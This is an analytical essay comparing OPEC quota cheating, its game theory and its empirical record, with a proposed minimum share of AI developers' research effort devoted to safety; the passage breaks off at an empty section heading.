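# Quota cheating in OPEC and commodity cartels as a model for how AI agreements break down

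## What is an output quota, and what would a floor on AI safety research be?

An output quota is the maximum amount that a member of a producers' agreement may produce in a given period. Oil exporters have set themselves quotas since 1982 and have often exceeded them. Some people who work on artificial intelligence now propose a related rule, a floor on safety research, under which every company that develops advanced AI would devote at least a fixed share of its research effort to making AI safe. Rival AI developers do not appear to have tried such a rule, so nobody knows how it would fail, although it is fairly well known how quotas fail. Little published work compares the two in detail, so conclusions about AI from the history of oil are inferences, even if the history itself is solid.

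### A small oil market

A cartel is a group of producers who agree on how much to sell, or at what price, in order to earn more than they would in competition. Suppose three oil-exporting countries, A, B and C, want a price at which the world buys 100 barrels a day. If producers outside the group supply 60 of those, the three can sell 40 between them. According to MERIP's *OPEC Since the Gulf War* (1992), when the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) began to assign quotas, it estimated world demand, subtracted the expected supply of non-members and divided the remainder among its members.

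A and B can each produce 20 barrels a day and C can produce 10, for a total of 50. If all three run every well, ten barrels too many reach the market and the price falls. So they agree that each will cut output by a fifth from a reference level called the baseline, which here is each country's capacity. The quotas are therefore 16, 16 and 8. Their spare capacity, which is the output they could bring to market quickly but are holding back, is 4, 4 and 2 barrels. Spare capacity can be very large in practice. By the economist Benjamin Zycher's figures, Saudi Arabia at times in the mid-1980s produced about 3.5 million barrels a day with capacity for about 10 million.

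Now suppose B produces 18 barrels, exceeding its quota of 16 by 2 barrels, or 12.5 percent. This is usually called cheating, or overproduction, which means the same thing but sounds less like an accusation. Both terms apply whether B's government planned the excess or a foreign company opened a new field there on schedule. The time it takes A and C to find out is the detection lag.

What happens next depends mostly on A. If A cuts its own output to 14, the total stays at 40 and the price holds. A is then the swing producer, the member that varies its output to offset changes in the others'. If A instead opens all its wells and the others follow, the three are in a price war. The other members might also persuade B to accept a compensation plan, under which B produces 14 barrels for as long as it had produced 18. The outsiders, who produce the other 60 barrels, sell at whatever price the members'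 restraint supports without giving up anything themselves.

Members also quarrel over baselines. In the same example, suppose A convinces the others that its true capacity is 22. The ceiling is still 40, but the baselines now add up to 52, and a proportional division gives A 16.9 barrels, B 15.4 and C 7.7. A has gained nearly a barrel a day without drilling any new wells, and B and C together have lost the same amount. Libnanews' *OPEC+: the alliance approves the calculation basis, not the new quotas* (2026) explains that when every OPEC+ member cuts by the same percentage, the member with the higher baseline gets the higher target. On November 29, 2026, ministers endorsed new assessments of each member's capacity as the reference for 2027 baselines. Hürriyet Daily News' *OPEC+ delays output decision amid shipping cost concerns* (2026) reports that some countries asked for further talks with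 the consultants. The ministers put off the decision on 2027 output until June.

Output below a quota is weak evidence that the quota is limiting production. *OPEC+ holds December oil output steady to support market stability* (Akpan, 2026) gives the December 2026 quotas of seven countries, which range from 841,000 barrels a day for Oman to 9.949 million for Russia and 10.478 million for Saudi Arabia. Yet most of the Gulf members were pumping well below their targets that autumn because the Iran war had disrupted their exports, according to The Business Times' *Opec+ keeps December oil output targets steady* (2026). A country in that position complies with its quota without choosing to produce less.

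### Private cartels and agreements between governments

Private companies that make such an agreement usually break the law. Competition law in the United States, the European Union and most other large economies forbids rivals to fix prices or divide production among themselves, because customers end up paying more. Those laws largely don't apply to governments that agree to limit output from their own territory, but these governments also have no court that will enforce another member's quota.

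OPEC's founders had in mind an older arrangement, in which a government sets quotas for companies under its authority. Juan Pablo Pérez Alfonzo, later Venezuela's minister of mines, lived for a time in the United States and admired the Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency that allotted production quotas to oil companies to steady prices. A history by AAPG, the American petroleum geologists' association, traces his idea of a global equivalent to that example. But OPEC's members are sovereign, so no authority stands over them as the state of Texas did over its oil companies.

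Iran, Iraq, Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Venezuela founded OPEC in Baghdad in September 1960. Its first resolution mentioned regulating output, but *OPEC production agreements* (OPEC Secretariat, 2003) recounts that the members took more than two decades to do so. Since 1982 they have normally had an overall ceiling and a quota for each country. They set a ceiling of 17.5 million barrels a day in March 1982, then approved 18.5 million for 1983 without settling how much each country should produce. Time's *OPEC’s failure to agree on quotas could bring it down* treated that omission as more important than the agreement itself. On December 10, 2016, a date given in the OPEC statement quoted in Rigzone's *OPEC+ Reaffirms Decision to Pause Production Hikes* (2025), OPEC and a group of other exporters, the largest of which was Russia, signed the Declaration of Cooperation. The wider group is called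 OPEC+ and had 21 member countries in November 2026, after the United Arab Emirates had quit OPEC in May.

### The safety floor

A safety floor here means a hypothetical agreement that each AI developer will devote at least a set share of its research labor to safety. Safety research includes finding out whether an AI system pursues the goals its developers intended, testing it for dangerous abilities, and building ways to monitor and stop it. Research that makes AI systems more able is called capabilities research. The two overlap. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, acknowledges that most research will probably be a mixture.

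Research labor used to mean people, but it now has to include AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks, such as writing and running code, with little supervision. TheZvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* repeats a figure that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks. The figure is rough and self-reported, but it is enough to make a headcount misleading. If a developer has 100 researchers and 20 work on safety, its safety share by headcount is 20 percent. If it also runs agents that do the work of 300 more researchers, all on capabilities, the true share is 5 percent. Research labor therefore means the work of human researchers and AI agents that goes into developing AI, together with the computing power the agents use. Counting both requires a rate for converting agents' work into researchers' work, and the parties to a floor could argue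 over that rate much as oil producers argue over baselines.

The denominator matters as much as the percentage. AI Futures Project suggests that the US government require companies to use, for example, at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results they publish, or for donations to outside safety nonprofits. That leaves at most 5% for capabilities, which in the proposal includes training, experiments and running AIs. Safety would therefore get about 83% of the 30% not reserved for customers. If the 25% floor applied only to that 30%, it would require just 7.5% of a company's total computing power, less than a third as much.

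No safety floor appears to be in force as of the end of November 2026, either by law or by agreement between developers. The AI Futures Project scheme is a proposal, which its writers would pilot at 5 to 20 percent. Others have put forward looser variants:

- ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a forum post of November 19, asks for commitments that would take effect at a set score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI ability on which the post puts the model GPT-6 Astra at 169. The 25% comes from nuclear plants, where by ptd's estimate safety often takes 20 to 30% of capital costs. The post itself calls the figure obviously not enough.
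- IFP, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, would first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks. Past a threshold, policy would encourage companies to move resources out of those activities and into safety research or the wider use of existing AI.

On September 29, 2026, six AI companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary text that provides for internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The terms described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* include no minimum share for safety. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), lists five headings for legislation, and a minimum share is not among them. The five are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits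 on self-improvement, and pacing. His earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), was one of the 2026 calls to pace AI development, as was a statement signed by more than 1,200 employees of AI companies and reported in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. In the earlier essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, including public information and advocacy. He gives no number, so an outsider could not tell whether the company had fallen short.

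### A cap on a quantity and a fixed share

A floor on safety research resembles an output quota because it limits how much capabilities work a developer can do. If L is the developer's total research labor and s is the minimum share that must go to safety, then safety work must be at least s × L, and capabilities work can be at most (1 − s) × L. A developer that exceeds this limit is in much the same position as country B with its 18 barrels.

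But an oil quota is a number of barrels, and it stays put when a country drills new wells. The ceiling under a floor moves with L. With s at 20 percent and research labor starting at 100 units, it moves like this:

| Total research labor | Safety work, at least | Capabilities work, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 80 |
| 125 | 25 | 100 |
| 300 | 60 | 240 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 800 |

Under a 20 percent floor, a developer that triples its research labor from 100 units to 300 can put 240 units into capabilities and still comply with the agreement. That is 2.4 times its entire original labor. Once labor grows by more than 25 percent, the permitted capabilities work exceeds that original total. To hold capabilities work at the original 80 units while total labor tripled, the floor would have to rise from 20 percent to about 73 percent.

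Oil quotas can also grow with capacity, but more slowly. If new wells raise a country's assessed capacity, they can raise its baseline and then its quota, so over many years a quota may come to resemble a share of capacity. But OPEC+ members have to negotiate a new baseline, and the current round will run well into 2027. Under a safety floor, the permitted amount grows as soon as the labor does. Oilfields also take years to develop, whereas a developer can add AI agents about as fast as it can get the computing power to run them.

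AI Futures Project notes that a constant percentage adds most of its delay while AI systems are still relatively weak, when the group thinks delay is less valuable than it would be later. It proposes measuring capabilities regularly and adjusting the percentages. That might work, but it would replace a fixed rule with recurring negotiations (or recurring lobbying, if a government sets the percentages), and oil producers have had much of their trouble when negotiating shares repeatedly.

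The two rules also require different things. Country B complies by leaving oil in the ground, which can't be done well or badly. A developer under a floor has to carry out research, and poor research would count toward the required share as much as good research would.

### Who gains

A successful oil cartel raises prices, so buyers pay more and producers earn more per barrel, including those outside the cartel. A safety floor is meant to benefit people who have no part in the agreement, because an AI system that escapes its developer's control or helps someone carry out an attack could harm them too. Developers would bear the burden first, through slower progress, and customers would bear some of it by waiting longer for better products.

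Both kinds of agreement still benefit outsiders. An AI developer that never signed would benefit from any safety the signatories' work produced, and it could keep all its own researchers on capabilities and gain ground on them. Oil producers outside OPEC have long been able to sell at the higher prices OPEC's cuts support without cutting their own output.

A floor that companies agree among themselves may face legal problems even if their intentions are good. Amodei has written that some forms of coordination between AI companies are "legally challenging, and will require government support", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The most likely obstacle is the law against private cartels, since developers who agree to limit the share of their effort that goes into better products are restraining something they compete over. A government-imposed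 floor would avoid much of that difficulty and would resemble the Texas Railroad Commission more than OPEC. A floor between the United States and China would resemble OPEC again, because no authority sits above the parties.

Some of the problems with oil quotas probably arise because rivals have promised restraint and each would profit from a little less of it. AI developers would be in the same position. Other parts of the quotas' history may be specific to oil, which has countable barrels, a daily price, and idle wells that one large exporter can open at will. Which causes of cheating, and which responses to it, depend on features that only oil has?

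## Why does a producer exceed a quota it has agreed to?

Economists usually start with an explanation that applies to any cartel, not just one that sells oil. When a producer sells an extra unit, the price falls a little for everyone, but the extra revenue goes to that producer alone. Each producer is therefore tempted to exceed its quota.

### Five producers

Five producers sell the same product, which costs each of them 10 per unit to make. The price is 100 minus their total output, so if they make 45 units between them, the price is 55.

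If the five acted as one company, they would choose the total output Q that maximizes their joint profit, (90 − Q) × Q. The best choice is Q = 45, which earns them 45 on each of 45 units, or 2,025 in total. An equal split gives each producer a quota of 9 and a profit of 405.

Now one of them makes a tenth unit while the others stay at 9. The price falls to 54, and the cheater earns 44 on each of 10 units, for a total of 440, a gain of 35. Each of the other four loses 9, or 36 between them. The group is worse off by only 1, so the cheater's gain comes from the other members.

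The cheater can raise its output further. With the others making 36 units in total, a producer that makes q units earns (54 − q) × q, which is largest when q is 27. At that output, the price drops to 37, the cheater earns 729, and the others earn 243 each. The cheater would be exceeding its quota by 200 percent, which few oil exporters would have the spare capacity to attempt.

The other four can make the same calculation. If all five pursue their own profit, the result is the Cournot outcome, in which each producer chooses the most profitable output given what the others are making. Here each produces 15 units, for a total of 75, and earns 225 at a price of 25. All of them would prefer the 405 each would earn if everyone produced 9, but if they set output only once, none would have a reason to stop at 9.

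### How much the future has to count

Oil exporters choose their output repeatedly. Suppose the five agree that each will make 9 units as long as everyone has done so, and that after any breach each will make 15 units forever. A producer that complies earns 405 in every period, while one that cheats earns 729 once and 225 in every later period. Cheating therefore earns a producer 324 more now and 180 less in each later period.

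To compare the two, we need the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of profit received a period from now. If it is 0.9, a producer regards 100 next period as worth 90 today. Writing the discount factor as δ, a loss of 180 in every future period is worth 180 × δ / (1 − δ) today. Restraint pays if that is at least 324, which rearranges to:

δ ≥ (729 − 405) / (729 − 225) = 324 / 504 = 0.643

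The numerator of the fraction is the profit a producer gains by cheating, and the denominator is how far its profit falls once the others respond. If a period is a year, a discount factor of 0.643 corresponds to an interest rate of about 56 percent, so only a very impatient producer would cheat.

The calculation so far assumes that the other producers respond after one period. If they take three periods to detect cheating, the cheater earns 729 three times before its profit drops to 225. Because the punishment is three periods away, δ³ replaces δ in the condition. δ³ must be at least 0.643, so δ must be at least 0.863. The matching interest rate falls to about 16 percent a period, and a government short of money might well discount future profits at a higher rate.

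The length of a period matters a lot. If a period is one month, and a producer values next month's profit at 99 percent of this month's, the threat would deter cheating even with a lag of three and a half years. In this model, impatience and slow detection explain little cheating unless one of them is extreme.

The assumption that the others will punish forever is more doubtful, because they lose money in a price war too and so have good reason to end it. If they return to their quotas after one period, the cheater has gained 324 and lost at most 180, so restraint isn't worthwhile however patient the producer is. If the war lasts two periods, restraint is worthwhile only if δ is at least 0.932.

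Spare capacity affects both the gain from cheating and the severity of the punishment. If none of the five producers can make more than 12 units, a lone cheater gains only 99. But the punishment is also much milder, because full competition then leaves each producer with 360 instead of 225. As a result, the required discount factor rises slightly to 0.688.

Restraint is also harder to sustain in larger groups. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), a review of research on cartels, explains that each member's share of the joint profit shrinks as the group grows, while a cheater can still take a large part of the market. In the same example with equal quotas, two producers need a discount factor of 0.529, ten need 0.752, and 21, the size of OPEC+, need 0.852.

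### Why small producers gain more

Suppose the five quotas still add up to 45, but one producer has 21 and the other four have 6 each. Costs and demand are unchanged. The table compares these two quota sizes with the original equal quota.

| Quota | Profit if everyone complies | Best output when cheating alone | Profit from cheating | Gain | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 270 | 25.5 | 650 | 141% | 0.894 |
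| 9 | 405 | 27 | 729 | 80% | 0.643 |
| 21 | 945 | 33 | 1,089 | 15% | 0.167 |

A lower price applies to every unit a producer sells, including those it would have sold anyway. If making one extra unit lowers the price by 1, a small producer already selling 6 units loses 6 on them, while a large producer already selling 21 loses 21. Other members bear the rest of the loss.

The small producer's most profitable output in the table is more than four times its quota, which is unrealistic for an oilfield. But the pattern also holds for modest breaches. If each producer can exceed its quota by a third, the small one raises its profit by 27 percent and the large one by 13 percent. The large producer therefore has the most to lose from a low price and the least to gain by exceeding its quota.

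### Secret cheating

These calculations assume that everyone eventually learns who cheated. In *A Theory of Oligopoly*, Stigler (1964) treated finding that out as the central difficulty. He assumed that the few large sellers in an oligopoly would like to act together, and asked how they could police an agreement that any of them would profit by breaking in secret.

Stigler considered sellers who break an agreement by privately offering customers a discount. Suppose each discount has a 1 percent chance of being discovered by a rival. If a seller offers it to 100 customers, the chance of at least one discovery is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. With 1,000 customers, discovery is almost certain. He concluded that sellers would tend to respect an agreement when dealing with many small buyers and break it for a few large ones.

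If nobody reports a discount, rivals have to infer it from lost business, but they also lose customers by chance. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares them to a dice player who loses 20 rounds of 50, then 40 of 100, then 400 of 1,000. The share of losses stays the same, but at some point the player decides that the die is unfair. Rivals can detect a discount sooner by sharing information. In one of Stigler's cases, ten sellers have 100 buyers, each with a 90 percent chance of staying with its usual seller. A seller that secretly cuts prices can raise its sales by about 50 percent before its rivals infer the cut if each watches only its own losses, but by only about 29 percent if the other nine pool their records.

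Stigler thought the ideal remedy was to fix each member's share of the market, inspect its output, and redistribute the gains and losses when members departed from their quotas. In the five-producer example, the member that gained 35 from a tenth unit would owe the others 36, so it would have no reason to make that unit. This works only if inspection is cheap and effective, and Stigler gave services as a case where it is not. Sellers also need to know what they are agreeing to, and he cited "directions of research" as a subject too nebulous for rivals to collude on easily.

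Cheating and poor monitoring broke up some of the cartels that Levenstein and Suslow reviewed, but more often the cause was new competitors or members failing to renegotiate their agreement when conditions changed. These findings don't fit well with the view many economists took from Stigler, that cheating would sooner or later destroy any cartel.

### Price wars in which nobody cheats

The economist James Friedman described the permanent punishment strategy in the five-producer example in 1971. In theory, the threat works so well that nobody ever has to carry it out. Green and Porter (1984) tried to explain why real cartels still have price wars in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*. In their model, each producer knows its own output and the market price, but can't observe the others' output or the strength of demand. A low price might mean either that someone has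 cheated or that customers are buying less.

The producers therefore agree on a trigger price. Whenever the market price falls below it, they all switch to Cournot output for a fixed number of periods and then return to their quotas.

Suppose the five producers face random changes in demand that multiply the price by a factor between 0.7 and 1.3, with every value equally likely. When everyone complies, the price averages 55 and varies from 38.5 to 71.5. A price below 39 triggers a price war lasting 12 periods, and the discount factor is 0.99. Even with full compliance, the price falls below 39 in about 1.5 percent of periods. The chance rises to 3.7 percent if one producer makes a tenth unit and to 59 percent if it makes 27. A price war costs each producer about 1,730 in present value. A producer gains 35 by making the tenth unit but adds about 38 to its expected losses, so every producer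 stays at its quota.

A price war still breaks out about once in 66 cooperative periods, even though nobody has cheated. Green and Porter state that "no firm ever defects from the cartel". The producers can all work out that nobody had an incentive to cheat, so demand must have been weak. But they still have to go through with the war. If they ignored low prices whenever they believed nobody had cheated, cheating would no longer carry a risk, and they would have no grounds for that belief.

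A group in this position may do better to set quotas somewhat above the level that maximizes joint profit. It gives up some income in good periods, but each member is less tempted to cheat, and price wars can be shorter or less frequent. The group could also pay to monitor what its members actually produce. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels much prefer this to fighting price wars.

Green and Porter's argument requires fairly special conditions. The industry has to be stable, members have to understand one another's costs, and output has to be the only thing they choose. Members also can't punish one producer separately, so everyone suffers when they suspect a breach.

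### Why a boom increases the temptation

Rotemberg and Saloner (1984), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*, assumed instead that everyone sees how strong demand is before choosing an output or a price, and afterwards sees what the others chose, so nobody can mistake weak demand for cheating. A later version appeared in 1986 as *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*.

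Suppose demand for the five producers' output jumps for one period, so that the price is 130 minus total output, and everyone expects demand to return to normal. The joint-profit quota rises to 12 units, and a producer that complies earns 720. A lone cheater would produce 36 units and earn 1,296. The gain from cheating rises from 324 to 576, but the punishment still costs the cheater 180 a period because it falls in ordinary periods. The discount factor needed for restraint therefore rises from 0.643 to 0.762. In a slump of the same size, it would be 0.444.

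If the discount factor is 0.7, the agreement holds in normal times and fails in the boom. The group can save it by raising the quotas to about 13.2 units each, which is just enough to make cheating unprofitable. The price is then about 64 instead of the 70 that would maximize joint profit. Rotemberg and Saloner found the same pattern with this kind of demand. The price still rises in a boom, but the gap between it and the monopoly price widens. When sellers choose prices instead of output and unit costs are constant, the price eventually falls as demand grows. If members can only cooperate fully or compete fully, the boom causes a price war.

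This depends on the boom being temporary. If demand stayed at the higher level, the gain from cheating and the future losses would grow in the same proportion, and the required discount factor would return to 0.643. It also depends on the shape of demand. Rotemberg and Saloner give a counterexample in which a boom weakens the temptation to cheat, because a given percentage change in price always changes demand by the same percentage.

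Green and Porter expect price wars after demand has been unexpectedly weak, while Rotemberg and Saloner expect them when demand is strong. Both pairs cite a cartel of American railroads that carried grain east from Chicago in the 1880s. Green and Porter give figures close to Porter's estimates for that cartel, which imply about one price war a year, lasting ten weeks. Rotemberg and Saloner reply that Porter found no sign that the wars followed unexpectedly low demand. The worst breakdowns came in 1881, 1884 and 1885, when the railroads carried between 5.1 and 7.7 million bushels a year on the route, compared with at most 4.1 million in the other years from 1880 to 1886.

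That is suggestive, but low freight rates attract freight, so the heavy traffic may have been partly a result of the price wars. Grain that couldn't go by lake had to go by rail, so Rotemberg and Saloner also counted the days from April to December when ships could not pass the Straits of Mackinac. The straits were closed for 58 days in both 1884, a year of severe price-cutting, and 1883, when Porter's index shows no breakdown.

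Their other main case is the American car industry, where production rose 45 percent in 1955 and fell 44 percent the next year. Timothy Bresnahan had earlier found that competitive pricing fitted the 1955 data, while collusive pricing fitted 1954 and 1956. His finding agrees with their theory, but it covers only one boom.

Oil may not follow the same pattern. Levenstein and Suslow cite work by Robert Staiger and Frank Wolak, who added investment in capacity to Rotemberg and Saloner's model and found that price wars in slumps are most likely where capacity is expensive and producers often reach its limits. Oil production seems to fit that description reasonably well, so the theory doesn't settle whether oil exporters should expect price wars in booms or in slumps.

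### Oil that stays in the ground

The models so far assume that a producer can replace what it sells. But an oil exporter has a limited stock, so a barrel it sells today is one it can't sell later. Griffin and Xiong (1997) concluded in *The Incentive to Cheat* that this substantially weakens the incentive to exceed a quota.

Suppose that each of the five producers values a barrel left in the ground at 20 in today's money, after production costs. This raises the effective cost of selling it now from 10 to 30. If the other four still produce 9 units each, a lone cheater would produce 17 units instead of 27, and its gain from cheating would fall from 324 to 64.

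The size of this effect depends on how the members set their quotas. If they also counted the value of unsold barrels when they made the agreement, they would choose quotas of 7 instead of 9. A cheater would then gain 196, the losses from a price war would also be smaller, and the required discount factor would again be 0.643. A finite resource makes cheating less attractive mainly when the quotas are looser than those the members would choose if they counted the value of their reserves.

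A government that urgently needs revenue is impatient. It puts a low value on oil it might sell in ten years and cares less about a future price war, so it has two reasons to overproduce. Griffin and Xiong allowed for this by giving OPEC's members different discount rates. They estimated the payoffs from the main strategies open to members, taking into account limited capacity, demand that barely reacts to price in the short run, and a substitute that replaces oil once the price is high enough. They calculated prices and payoffs for full competition, Cournot output and joint-profit maximization, and compared these with what OPEC had done.

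Okullo and Reynès found that OPEC's quotas favored small producers, which reduced those producers' incentive to cheat but didn't remove it. In the five-producer example, if the four small producers get quotas of 8 instead of 6 and the large one gives up the difference, a small producer's gain from cheating falls from 141 percent to 95 percent. The minimum discount factor at which it will keep to its quota falls from 0.894 to 0.717. Okullo and Reynès note that small, high-cost producers also tended to get more than a proportionate share under the Texas Railroad Commission.

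Griffin and Xiong concluded that punishing cheaters was a dominant strategy for Saudi Arabia, meaning that it paid better than the alternatives whatever the other members did. This would make the threat of a price war much more believable, because it wouldn't depend on every member agreeing to fight. Yet for part of the mid-1980s, Saudi Arabia left most of its capacity idle.

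## How much did OPEC members overproduce, and did the quotas restrain them at all?

OPEC's members exceeded their quotas most of the time, but estimates of the average excess differ by a factor of about three. *The Emperor Has No Clothes* (Colgan 2014) compared monthly output with quotas from 1982 to 2009 and found that OPEC as a whole overproduced 96 percent of the time. Its nine principal members exceeded their quotas by an average of 10 percent, or 1.8 million barrels a day, which was more than Libya's output in 2009. *All Time Cheaters versus Cheaters in Distress* (Dibooglu and AlGudhea) covered January 1986 to March 2004 and put OPEC's average excess at 3.4 percent.

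The table shows how often each member exceeded its quota, by Colgan's count, and its average excess, by Dibooglu and AlGudhea's.

| Member | Months above quota, 1982–2009 | Average excess, 1986–2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | 100% | 3.0% |
| Indonesia | not counted | −1.7% |
| Iran | 72% | 1.0% |
| Iraq (to March 1998) | 82% | not counted |
| Kuwait | 90% | 3.8% |
| Libya | 83% | 2.9% |
| Nigeria | 88% | 3.5% |
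| Qatar | 90% | 5.0% |
| Saudi Arabia | 82% | 4.1% |
| United Arab Emirates (UAE) | 96% | 17.6% |
| Venezuela | 77% | 1.9% |

### Why the two averages differ

The choice of members explains little of the gap. Colgan's nine countries exclude Indonesia, which was below its quota on average, and Iraq, which had no quota after March 1998. But a simple average of Dibooglu and AlGudhea's figures for the same nine countries is only 4.8 percent. Their overall figure of 3.4 percent is lower because it compares OPEC's total output with its total quota, so a smaller producer such as the UAE has less weight.

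The production figures probably matter more. Dibooglu and AlGudhea used OPEC's own statistics. Colgan used estimates from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), because a member that overproduces has a reason to under-report its output. By the EIA's estimates, Algeria exceeded its quota in every month, but by OPEC's figures it was 9.2 percent below its quota in at least one month. Algeria may not have misreported anything, though. It produces a lot of condensate, a very light oil that comes up with natural gas. The EIA generally counts condensate as crude oil, while OPEC's quotas exclude it.

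Estimates of overproduction also depend on the years covered. Galkin, Atalla and Ren (2018), in *An Estimation of the Drivers Behind OPEC's Quota Decisions*, list the second quarter of 2004 among the periods of highest overproduction on record. Dibooglu and AlGudhea's data end just before that quarter. Colgan mentions that Smith (2008) found average overproduction of only 4 percent, using what appeared to be the same data for different years.

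A member's average can also make it look more compliant than it chose to be. Kuwait's output ranged from 98.9 percent below its quota to 93.3 percent above it. Iraq's invasion in 1990 shut down nearly all of Kuwait's production, and those months pull its average down. Colgan believes that when members produced less than their quotas, the reason was often a strike or an accident.

### Budget shortfalls and impatience

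Most OPEC governments depend heavily on oil revenue, so when the price falls, they can try to make up the loss by selling more oil. Dibooglu and AlGudhea tested whether recent price changes helped predict a member's overproduction, after accounting for its past overproduction. They did for Algeria, Iran, Kuwait, Nigeria and Venezuela, but not for the other five members. Those five include Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which have large reserves and small populations, and Indonesia, which has a more varied economy. Apart from Kuwait, the countries that responded to prices had governments that were often short of money.

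The same study's simulations of how each member would react to a price change support the budget explanation less well. After a change of ordinary size, Libya, Nigeria, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the UAE ended up above their quotas whether the price had risen or fallen. Iran and Kuwait produced less than their quotas after a rise and more after a fall, as a government trying to balance its budget would. Most members behaved this way only when Dibooglu and AlGudhea simulated a change 100 times the ordinary size. If an ordinary monthly change is around 5 percent, that would be five times the price of oil. This result comes from extending the fitted equations far beyond the data, so it is weak evidence about how governments behave in a real price collapse.

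Their estimates also suggest that, for OPEC as a whole, unusual falls in overproduction fade faster than unusual rises. A fall shrinks by about 35 percent a month, so half of it disappears in less than two months. A rise shrinks by only about 8 percent a month, so it takes almost nine months for half of it to disappear.

Financial trouble can reduce output as well as raise it. Galkin and colleagues, from KAPSARC, a research center in Riyadh, and a Chinese oil company's institute, report that Venezuela produced an average of 98 percent of its quota between 2000 and 2016. Strikes, political conflict and an economic crisis had damaged its oil industry, and after oil prices fell, its national oil company struggled to borrow money and pay its contractors. Venezuela could not easily have pumped more, so its average is weak evidence that the quota restrained it.

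A related explanation is impatience, which Griffin and Xiong allowed for in their estimates. The oil economist Morris Adelman argued in 1986 that a government that pumps more when its revenue falls is in effect discounting the future more heavily. But researchers can't observe a government's discount rate directly and have to infer it from the government's finances or behavior, so much of the evidence for impatience is also evidence for budget trouble.

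Colgan's data, which are slightly more independent evidence, show that countries with more oil reserves per inhabitant extract a smaller share of their reserves each year, as we would expect if richer governments are more able to wait. But this concerns how fast countries use up their oil over decades, and a patient government may still exceed its quota. The UAE had large reserves and few people, yet by Dibooglu and AlGudhea's figures it exceeded its quota by far more than any other member, which neither poverty nor impatience explains very well.

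### Capacity built to win a larger quota

A rich country might overproduce because it has invested in new wells. *On quota violations of OPEC members* (Ghoddusi, Nili and Rastad, 2017) models a cartel in which members choose how much capacity to build and quotas depend partly on capacity. A member that builds more capacity than its current quota lets it use strengthens its claim to a larger quota in the next negotiation. Until then, the extra wells it paid for earn nothing unless it opens them and risks punishment.

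Quarterly data for 1995 to 2007 were consistent with the model, but they don't prove that governments built capacity for this purpose, since governments might have expected demand to grow. Still, the model might help explain the UAE's behavior. Galkin and colleagues note that the country had expanded its production and planned to continue.

Ghoddusi and colleagues also found that physical capacity restrained members in good times, while quotas did so in bad times. When demand is strong, members may already be pumping nearly all they can, so they can't raise output much above their quotas. When demand is weak, wells are idle and the quota is the main thing keeping them closed. Limited capacity therefore reduces the temptation to cheat that Rotemberg and Saloner expected in a boom, because a producer at full capacity can't sell more.

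Spare capacity matters to cheating even when a country built it for some other reason. Ibrahim, using data for 2000 to 2012, attributes OPEC's cheating mainly to the amount of spare capacity its members had, and finds no significant direct effect of the cheating on oil prices. But spare capacity is partly just a precondition, since a country can't cheat without it but still needs a reason to use it.

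### Size

In the five-producer example, small producers had more to gain from cheating than large ones, but the evidence from OPEC is contradictory. In *Heterogeneous noncompliance with OPEC's oil production cuts*, Parnes (2019) grouped ten members by output and found that the three largest producers (Saudi Arabia, Iran and Venezuela) and the four smallest (Libya, Indonesia, Algeria and Qatar) cheated more often and by more than the middle three (the UAE, Nigeria and Kuwait).

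Dibooglu and AlGudhea's figures show nearly the opposite pattern. If we average them over Parnes's groups, the largest and the smallest producers both averaged 2.3 percent over their quotas, and the middle group averaged 8.3 percent over. The UAE accounts for most of the middle group's excess, but Nigeria and Kuwait still averaged 3.7 percent over. In Colgan's data, the UAE exceeded its quota in 96 percent of months, while Iran and Venezuela did so least often of any members.

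The findings may conflict because the researchers measured different things, though that is only a guess. Parnes's title refers to production cuts, and a country that always produces 15 percent above its quota could still cut its output promptly whenever OPEC asked. A researcher who measured changes in output would find that country compliant, while one who measured levels would find it the worst offender. Dibooglu and AlGudhea themselves concluded that small and large producers did not differ in their cheating, and the safest conclusion is probably that size alone predicts little about who cheats.

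### Cheating because others cheat

Members also tend to overproduce at the same time. Galkin and colleagues estimated how much each of eight members raised output when the others' ratio of output to quota rose by 1 percent. Qatar's output rose by about 0.8 percent, Iran's by 0.7, Kuwait's and the UAE's by between 0.3 and 0.4, and Saudi Arabia's by about 0.1. *A Non-Linear Analysis of the Nature of Quota Violations*, which covers nine members, also reports that one country's violations rise with the others'.

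Some of this may be imitation or retaliation. But all members sell into the same market, so a rise in demand gives each a reason to pump more even if none is watching the others. The two explanations are hard to separate without data on what each government knew when it decided how much to produce.

Saudi Arabia's response to cheating matters most because it is the largest producer and has the most capacity to punish other members. Dibooglu and AlGudhea modeled Saudi overproduction, overproduction by the rest of OPEC, and the oil price together, and found no significant relationship between Saudi cheating and cheating by the other members. When the others exceeded their quotas by ordinary amounts, Saudi Arabia did not cut its own output to compensate, and in the long run each side overproduced regardless of what the other did.

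When they simulated unusually heavy cheating, Saudi Arabia raised its own output in response. They describe this as tit-for-tat, or copying what the other side has just done. James Griffin and William Neilson had similarly found that Saudi Arabia tolerated minor cheating but responded forcefully once it became serious. As with the large price changes, though, the new evidence for retaliation comes from a simulation of unusual conditions. The new data also begin in 1986, so they don't cover Saudi Arabia's behavior in the first years of the quota system.

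If the pattern is real, each member could cheat a little without provoking anyone. That would fit the many members whose overproduction averaged no more than about 5 percent.

### Whether the quotas changed what members produced

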